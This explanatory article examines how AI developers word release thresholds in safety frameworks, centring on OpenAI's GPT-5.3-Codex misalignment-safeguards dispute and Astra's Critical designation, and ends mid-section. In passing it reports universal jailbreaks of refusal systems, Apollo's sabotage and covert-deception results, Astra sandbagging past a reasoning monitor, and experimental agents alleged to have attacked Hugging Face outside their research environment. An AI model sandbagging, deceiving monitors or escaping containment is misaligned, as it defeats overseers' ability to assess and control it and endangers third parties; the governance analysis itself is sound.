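# How AI Developers Set Release Thresholds That Outsiders May Read Differently

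## What a release threshold is and who reads it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks cover help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. For each of these, the developer sets a capability threshold, which describes a level of ability it considers too dangerous to release without added protections, called safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and guarding its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft. A release threshold combines the two by allowing a model with that level of ability to be released only once the safeguards are in place.

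The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. So "over the threshold" usually means the second question now applies, but people often hear it as "too dangerous to release".

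### How a release decision runs

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could happen and what part an AI model would play in it. The harm has to be severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It also has to be one that people could not already cause with older tools.

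OpenAI uses the threat model to set two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives "novices" with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development.

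No one can test that biology threshold directly, so OpenAI runs automated tests of related skills. For each test, it sets in advance an indicator threshold (OpenAI's phrase is "indicative threshold"), which is a score at which the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower work can follow, including laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to draw out the ability. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined adversary could get from it. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

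The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more study. If it has crossed, a second report lists the ways harm could still happen, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

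Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report covers many models. The last step at both companies is publication. For a single model, they normally publish a system card, a report on tests and safeguards, when the model is released.

OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. Further benchmarks and expert-led assessments followed. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that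 the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

OpenAI released a model at the top level of its scale 27 days after the first warning. Anyone who thinks reaching a threshold should stop a release will find this alarming. By OpenAI's account, the threshold was a set of conditions for release, and the company had met them.

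A threshold can also apply at points other than public release. OpenAI required safeguards for Astra's internal deployment, meaning its use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

### Four things a threshold can measure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four things a developer could set a limit on, including capability.

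A compute threshold sets a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The calculations are easy to count, and a developer can apply the limit before the model exists. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same computing power, so a small model can be dangerous while a much larger one is harmless. The Forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter.

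A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can do this because they have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record for harms such as attacks with AI-designed pathogens, and their estimates rely on expert opinion.

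Capability thresholds describe what a model can do or help someone do. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The threshold covers only weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Meta's framework is the standard example of an outcome threshold. Meta begins with a catastrophe it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It then writes scenarios that could lead to that catastrophe and assesses whether its model would uniquely enable one of them. Meta also takes into account how it plans to release the model, so a model it could offer through a closed service might fail the assessment if Meta planned to publish the weights.

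*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. The nine include Meta's, so the categories are not strictly separate. According to the Forum, capability is a workable compromise because it is closer to actual harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. Companies probably also prefer capability thresholds because a risk threshold would oblige them to name a tolerable chance of mass death and defend it in public, whereas a capability threshold lets them describe a skill. The drawback is that capability thresholds then rely on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", where aviation uses a number.

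### From voluntary policy towards law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish their own frameworks; four more joined later. By the end of 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into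 law, including California with Senate Bill 53 and the EU with the AI Act and its code of practice. Companies have also continued to revise their frameworks. Anthropic's had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) has added a new kind of capability level to its own. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026.

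### Who reads the text, and for what

Regulators want something they can check a company's conduct against. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European requirements. The framework uses "systemic" risk to cover the terms of both bodies of law. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that "catastrophic risk" in its policy has its plain meaning and follows no statute. An official comparing these documents cannot assume that similar words cover the same harms.

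Watchdogs and independent critics compare versions of a framework and look for wording that would let the developer avoid its commitments. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected to how the 2025 text handles the level of assurance and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". Another, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, regretted the loss of the old Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI had dropped because they played no part in its decisions. The critic had been using them to compare how dangerous different models were, which was a sensible use of a four-level scale.

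Rival developers borrow from each other's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that its two internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track. Rivals also have reason to watch each other for relaxed safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic both leave themselves some room to adjust if a competitor moves ahead without comparable protection.

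Customers want to know how a threshold will affect the product. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Investors can read the same passages for signs of delay and expense. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for weeks, and Constantin said the new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

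Staff can use a framework as grounds for a complaint. Anthropic's employees may report suspected violations anonymously, and since early 2026 they have also had a way to raise informal queries, according to Anthropic's (2026) update log. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, so these employees judge the framework with far more information than outsiders have.

The public mostly learns about thresholds from the press, and wants to know whether a model is safe. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* shows how press coverage can change a threshold's meaning. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, High describes what a model can do before accounting for safeguards, so a High model with strong safeguards might pose little risk. The phrase "risk level" suggests that High measures the risk itself. The wording is understandable,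 since OpenAI used to speak of a "medium risk threshold" for earlier models.

### The developer's problem

When a developer sets a release threshold, it chooses a level of danger and the words to describe it. The developer can decide what it means by those words, but it cannot know which reading other people will hold it to months or years later, when a model is close to the threshold and a lot of money depends on the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each assigned questions of interpretation internally. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rules on whether the framework covers a given model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy requires. Those rulings determine what each company does, but a regulator or a newspaper can still read the wording differently.

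In early 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the point where AI would compress two years of AI progress into one. After readers pointed out that the wording needed clarifying, Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one year is then a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Researchers who get twice as much done may produce a much smaller gain, because doubling one input to research does not necessarily double the output. A model that doubled their productivity could therefore be over the threshold on one reading and well under it on the other. Anthropic chose the reading based on the rate of capability advances and rewrote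 the text in April.

No test of the model could have resolved this uncertainty, because it was about how people would read the threshold. Better tests would reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, though that uncertainty is also serious. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

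Disagreement about what a threshold's wording means is also different from uncertainty about where real danger begins. A developer that knew exactly how much its model helps a novice would still have to estimate how many novices would try and how many would succeed, and decide how much harm is too much. The industry has no common answer to that last question. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Frontier Model Forum speaks of tens of billions. Research on threats can narrow the factual uncertainty, and the rest is a value judgement. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a model "significantly" helps.

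In practice the three occur together and are easy to confuse. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it was reporting doubt about the model. It is a question about the text whether OpenAI's duties for Critical models already apply to a model that might be Critical. Three more weeks of testing removed the doubt about Astra but did not answer that question.

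## Where the wording of a threshold allows more than one reading

Readers can interpret a threshold differently because its wording is vague or ambiguous. A term is vague when it has no sharp boundary. People roughly agree on what "significant" means, for example, but disagree about where it begins. A text is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, as Anthropic's phrase about two years of progress in one did. A developer can make a term less vague by giving a number, but to remove an ambiguity it must first choose between the meanings, because a number doesn't help until readers know what it measures. Many phrases in published frameworks are both vague and ambiguous.

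### How much help counts

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", that is, help they would not otherwise have had. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025, this could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Suppose 10,000 people with basic training try to make a known weapon and one succeeds because of the model. Someone who considers the average novice will say the help was not meaningful, because that novice gained almost nothing, while someone who counts attacks will say it was, because a single success could kill thousands. They would need to agree on what to measure before agreeing on a percentage could help. Anthropic's "significantly help" is ambiguous in the same way.

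Test scores do not resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model released on 5 February 2026. Every model OpenAI compared beat the median expert's score of 22.1 per cent on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but fell short of the median expert's 42 per cent on 108 questions about errors in laboratory protocols. A novice with GPT-5.3-Codex therefore has an assistant that is better than a typical specialist at one job and worse at another. OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology, so the ambiguity did not affect this model's classification. It would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether it had reached the threshold for the first time.

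The High threshold for cybersecurity has a similar problem. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and the 2025 framework gives two examples, both involving automation. The April 2025 commentary raised the concern that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automated anything. A model that lets ten people do the work of a hundred could be over the threshold, because the framework introduces its examples with "including". But in the system card, OpenAI wrote "including either" and then analysed past incidents under "these two routes", as though there were no others.

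The safeguards half of a release threshold also depends on words of degree. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For GPT-5.3-Codex, hired testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the system that blocks dangerous requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat it across a range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because jailbreaks are hard to find and its other monitoring could catch people who used one. A reader who judges sufficiency by how well a safeguard holds against a skilled attacker could conclude the opposite from the institute's ten-hour result.

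### Compared with what

OpenAI measures help to novices against "tools available in 2021", before chatbots were in wide use. Fixing the date makes sense because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold. But it also means that a new model can be High even if it gives a novice no more help than a rival's model that has been on sale for a year. People who take "over the threshold" to mean "makes the world more dangerous" will naturally compare the new model with what is already available, not with the tools of 2021.

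OpenAI uses several baselines. Its criteria for which dangers to track include a date only as an example ("e.g., available as of 2021"). Its threshold for AI self-improvement uses researchers' productivity in 2024. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from models that other companies have already deployed, which changes from month to month.

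OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses two baselines in one scale. The lowest of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and gives no date for the comparison. The middle tier again compares models with the tools of 2021. A model that adds little to what anyone can find online in 2026, but a great deal to the tools of 2021, fits both descriptions. OpenAI would presumably put it in the middle tier, but an official who started at the lowest tier and stopped at the first matching description would put it in the lowest.

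Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" does not specify whether other companies' models count as alternatives. Two companies might finish equally capable models in the same week, either of which would be enough to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios. If each model counts as an alternative to the other, neither uniquely enables the scenario, and both companies can release. If the comparison is with a world that has no such models, both are over the threshold. OpenAI specifies in its own criteria that the comparison is with what people could do "without access to frontier AI".

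The wording also leaves unclear how much the model must contribute. A group may have every skill an attack requires except one, and need a model only for the missing step. On a strict reading, the model did not uniquely enable the attack, because the group's own skills also enabled it. On a looser reading, it is enough that the group would have failed without the model. The strict reading would exempt models that help capable groups, which are the groups most likely to succeed.

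### Where the model is running

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires different safeguards for a High cyber model depending on who uses it. "External deployment" requires safeguards against misuse, while "large-scale internal deployment" requires safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI does not define "large-scale". A model that writes code for every team would surely qualify, but one that thirty engineers test for two weeks might not. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards before a High model is "deployed", without a qualifier, which most of the public would take to mean released.

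It is harder to tell whether testing a model counts as large-scale deployment. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of AI agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. Hundreds of agents sounds large-scale, but OpenAI was testing them and had not put them to work for its staff, so it could argue that it had not deployed them at all.

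Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. Their question makes sense only if the requirement for those safeguards applied to the models involved. If research and internal deployment are separate stages, as OpenAI now treats them, a test run may fall outside the requirement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does little to clarify this, since it covers internally used models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

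### A trigger or a warning sign

Readers can agree on what a threshold measures and still disagree about what happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic's original policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, required stronger safeguards. One test for ASL-3 measured autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The policy set the threshold at success on half of a set of tasks, at least 10 per cent of the time.

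In 2024 an outside reader understood the policy to require the stronger ASL-3 safeguards for any model that reached this score. In its evaluation report that May, Anthropic treated the same score as a "yellow line", or early warning. The reader accused Anthropic of ignoring its own policy and said it should formally raise the threshold or declare that the old one no longer applied. No model had reached the score, so Anthropic had not broken the policy, but the reader objected that Anthropic had implied it would not have to respond as promised if one did. In October the reader withdrew the accusation after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and did not really contain the commitment.

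From the start, the reader noticed that the score, taken literally, seemed to define ASL-3, but assumed Anthropic meant it as a safety buffer, set low enough that a model would reach it well before becoming dangerous. Another passage in the policy supported that assumption. When a model just reaches the score, the same test results have different implications under each reading. If the score defines ASL-3, the model is already at the dangerous level. If the score is a buffer, the model is still some way below that level, but the developer must act now. If it is a yellow line, the developer must investigate further and may find that no safeguards are required.

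The withdrawal showed that the text could not support an accusation of breach, which is a weakness in a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to its word. The withdrawal did not establish that Anthropic's reading was better.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex caused a related confusion. In the system card, OpenAI explained that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and wrote, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold". On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone who saw only the post would have thought that tests had shown the model reached the threshold, when OpenAI had applied the High classification as a precaution.

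### The clause behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The tests came close to settling whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold, but they did not settle it. Based on a study of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm, OpenAI concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It used one test for each skill and set an indicator threshold for each test, which the system card calls a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, while earlier models had always missed at least one.

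GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level hacking puzzles, and only slightly better on a test of finding and exploiting weaknesses in web applications, where it scored 90 per cent against 87. Its large gain was on OpenAI's cyber range, a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire operation. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios (80 per cent), compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex.

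OpenAI described passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. One limitation of the tests is that the simulated networks lack the active defences of a well-protected target. Irregular, an outside security company, ran a separate set of multi-stage scenarios, and the model solved none.

Once OpenAI had designated the model High, its framework determined which safeguards were required. The relevant row in the table of tracked categories has three columns, summarised here.

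| Capability threshold | Associated risk | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Attackers could automate and scale up existing kinds of attack. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks | High-standard security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment; support for cyberdefence |

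Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to cause severe harm, such as a major cyberattack.

OpenAI described extensive safeguards against misuse in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. In a note near the end, it added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a High cyber model needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurred together with long-range autonomy. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, so on this reading the model did not require misalignment safeguards.

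The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety commitments, disagreed. Nolan (2026) reported its allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group read the requirement as unconditional, so the misalignment safeguards had to be in place because the model was High in cybersecurity.

### Testing the two readings against the framework

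The layout of the row favours the unconditional reading. The phrase about autonomy is in the column that describes the risk, and the safeguards column gives the requirement without mentioning autonomy. The requirement is already limited to "large-scale internal deployment", and if OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be another condition, that was the obvious place to add it. The framework also states that each capability threshold has a corresponding class of safeguards, which suggests that crossing the threshold is enough to require those safeguards.

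The same row supports OpenAI's reading. The last column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so each one presumably addresses a risk in the column beside it. Misalignment safeguards would obviously address only one of those risks, the one that arises with autonomy. OpenAI also selects safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways harm could occur in a particular deployment. A model that cannot act alone for long cannot cause the harm that arises with autonomy, so a misalignment safeguard would have nothing to prevent.

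A second table covers research categories, which are dangers that OpenAI is studying but does not yet fully track. For one of these, long-range autonomy, the table lists the response of requiring a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. Without the row heading, this requirement would apply to every High model, including those that OpenAI had designated High only for biology. It makes sense only for models that already have long-range autonomy. So in this row OpenAI did make misalignment safeguards depend on both autonomy and a High designation, as it later said it had meant to do in the cyber row.

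But this weakens OpenAI's reading, because if an autonomous model that is High in any category already needs a misalignment report, the separate requirement in the cyber row adds very little. On the unconditional reading, both passages have a purpose, since High cyber models always need misalignment safeguards when used internally on a large scale, and other High models need them only if they are autonomous. OpenAI could fairly reply that the second table lists only "potential" responses, and that the cyber row turns one of them into a firm requirement. However, OpenAI did not explain in the framework how the tables relate.

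An appendix on misaligned models is a bigger problem for OpenAI. It lists five claims a developer could establish to show that the risk is under control, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence is tests showing that the model lacks long-range autonomy. If only models with long-range autonomy needed misalignment safeguards, this claim would be almost useless, because any model that could satisfy it would already be exempt. On the unconditional reading, the claim is useful because a High cyber model comes under the requirement and OpenAI can meet it by proving that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

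An intermediate reading fits the three passages better than either side's position. On this reading, the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI could have met it with evidence of the model's limits, without building anything new. This puts the burden of proof on OpenAI. It would have to demonstrate in a Safeguards Report that the model lacks autonomy, noting the weaknesses of the evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group would have to accept that demonstration. OpenAI's own reading makes autonomy a condition of the requirement, so the company has nothing to do until someone finds autonomy. The case for the intermediate reading is good but not conclusive, because OpenAI calls the contents of the appendix illustrative.

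### Whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI's evidence was weak under the intermediate reading. The company acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests a model on tasks it performs by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

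Other results in the OpenAI system card give conflicting evidence about whether the model can run a long campaign alone. Irregular found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. But OpenAI wrote that the cyber range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

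The definitions of High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy also overlap. One way for a model to be High in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, and a model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out such an attack without human direction. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had this High-level ability to automate operations, and a model with that ability would nearly meet the definition of long-range autonomy. Yet OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, and as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

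There is a case for doing so, because OpenAI regarded misuse by outsiders as the most immediate danger at this level and had some evidence about autonomy from its proxy tests. But those tests were better suited to guiding OpenAI's own judgement than to proving to anyone else that a capability was absent.

Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the sabotage tasks, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo also noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model is unable to do. The tasks were short, and Apollo had explicitly told the model to carry out the sabotage, so the scores do not show that it would attempt sabotage unprompted or could avoid detection. Apollo found low but nonzero rates of covert deception.

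OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of models for five months and considered the results a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed what a model had done and could not stop it in the act. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. OpenAI did not need to produce that report under its own reading of the requirement, but the watchdog's reading required protection that OpenAI acknowledged its monitoring did not yet provide.

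### What the parties replied

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The group later listed the case under "Evading the rules" in its article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

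The group also argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This may be the group's best point, because it does not depend on which reading is correct. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model that the clarification exempted. At the front of the card, OpenAI announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cyber ability, without mentioning that it thought one of them did not apply.

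After reading the documents, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework and said it was confident it had complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

Calvin's claim is hard to sustain, because a critic had noticed the ambiguity ten months earlier. In April 2025, the article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarised the cyber row, listing misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment but adding "probably". It said in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear". In another footnote, it examined the second table and the appendix without reaching a firm conclusion. The critic was not inclined to make excuses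 for OpenAI, which the article called "very untrustworthy" on AI safety.

OpenAI therefore did not invent the ambiguity in February 2026 to get out of a requirement. But the same footnotes also weaken its position, because they show that an outsider had publicly identified the problem in the month the framework appeared, while OpenAI wrote in February that it had only recently noticed it. The critic also leaned towards the unconditional reading, with a "probably". Although OpenAI wrote the framework, its reading was the weaker of the two on the wording alone.

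### What has happened to the clause

In the system card, OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the *Preparedness Framework*. It next published a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The middle tier of that document's cyber scale repeats most of the old definition of High cyber ability, but the cyber tiers contain neither the requirement for misalignment safeguards nor the phrase "in conjunction with". The danger of a model escaping control appears in a separate category, loss of control, whose tiers depend on autonomy and the ability to deceive. This separation is closer to what OpenAI said it had meant in 2025, but it does not clarify what the 2025 clause requires, and OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

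The new document is also OpenAI's official framework under California law. A watchdog repeating the Midas Project's accusation about a later model would have to start from a text that lacks the disputed clause. The clause remained in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI said in May was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. The company was also strengthening its monitoring and introducing alignment safeguards earlier in development. These changes could make the GPT-5.3-Codex question matter less in practice, since a company that protects all its internal deployments has less need to know which ones its framework covers.

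OpenAI's practice changed faster than the wording of the clause. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out initial guidelines for structured safety documentation during training and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. By early December 2026 OpenAI did not appear to have published an amended clause, so the note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card was still the only official guide to what the existing clause meant.

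## When a threshold counts as crossed, and what must follow

A developer can claim that a model has reached a capability threshold, that it may have reached it, or that testing has shown it has not. OpenAI made all three claims in the system card for Astra. It found that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity. In biology, it treated the model as High as a precaution and added that later laboratory studies might change this conclusion. In AI self-improvement, it found that the model had not reached High.

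Most disputes concern models that nobody has shown either to have or to lack the capability. Their treatment depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a framework requires safeguards only once someone has shown that a model has the capability, uncertainty favours release, and the people who want safeguards have to find the evidence. If it requires safeguards unless the developer shows that the model lacks the capability, the developer has to find the evidence, and uncertainty counts against release. A developer that accepts the second rule but cannot show that the capability is absent makes a precautionary designation.

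A developer can also shift the burden through how it scores a test. OpenAI ran four tests for High biology on Astra, and three came out above their indicator thresholds. In one of the three, a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the threshold of 80. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90. On the raw scores, only two of the four tests would have exceeded their thresholds. Counting refusals this way assumes the worst, which is reasonable when a refusal hides what the model knows.

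Claims that a model lacks a capability depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. Astra scored below the indicator threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for Critical biology. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI described the thresholds as preliminary. For three of the tests, it wrote that setting a threshold was difficult and that it had relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A reader who would have set lower thresholds could conclude from the same scores that Astra may have the capability, though not that it does.

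### A worked example

Suppose a developer believes, before testing, that there is a 20 per cent chance its new model has a dangerous capability. Its tests flag 95 per cent of models that have the capability and 30 per cent of models that don't.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would have the capability, and the tests would flag 190 of them. The tests would also flag 240 of the 800 models that lack it. Of the 430 flagged models, 190, or about 44 per cent, would have the capability. Of the 570 models not flagged, 10 would have it, or a little under 2 per cent.

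After a flag, the developer can truthfully report both that it has no definitive evidence of the capability and that it cannot rule the capability out. Someone who thinks a model crosses a threshold only when it more likely than not has the capability would say this model hasn't crossed it.

Whether the model needs safeguards is a separate matter, because the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. A miss means releasing a capable model without safeguards, and a false alarm means putting safeguards on a model that didn't need them. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that the model has the capability, the expected harm is 20*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. Safeguards are worth adding when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21, about 5 per cent.

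The flagged model, at 44 per cent, is far above that level. The untested model, at 20 per cent, is also above it, and the model with a clear result is below it. A developer that followed this rule would therefore put safeguards in place before testing and remove them only after a clear result.

People can accept all of these test results and still disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A company suffers much of the harm from a false alarm, through delays and annoyed customers, while people outside it suffer most of the harm from a miss. Someone who thought a miss was 100 times worse would want safeguards whenever the chance of danger was above 1 per cent, and a clear test result would not satisfy them.

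The required level of evidence also depends on what the developer has to do, because needlessly stopping all work on a model is much worse than needlessly adding safeguards. If a needless halt were ten times as bad as needless safeguards, a miss would be only twice as bad as a needless halt, and halting would make sense if the probability that the model has the capability were above 33 per cent. If a needless halt were as bad as a miss, the level would be 50 per cent and the flagged model would fall below it. So a developer can add safeguards to a model that may have a capability, and wait for firmer evidence before halting development, without being inconsistent. But outsiders can check that it is consistent only if it has said in advance how much evidence each response requires.

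Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation, and the detection rate of 95 per cent is especially doubtful. A model might deliberately underperform in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If the tests caught only 70 per cent of capable models, a clear result would leave a chance of nearly 10 per cent that the model was capable, and safeguards would still be due. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on one set of questions and hide the fact, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases. It had caught nearly all of them with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging in secret. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence of its ability to sandbag but little evidence of any inclination to do so.

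The starting estimate of 20 per cent will also rise as models improve. Once it passes about 41 per cent, even a clear result on the original tests leaves the model above the 5 per cent level. A developer could then get the same clear result as last year from the same tests and no longer be entitled to skip the safeguards.

### How Anthropic has handled the burden of proof

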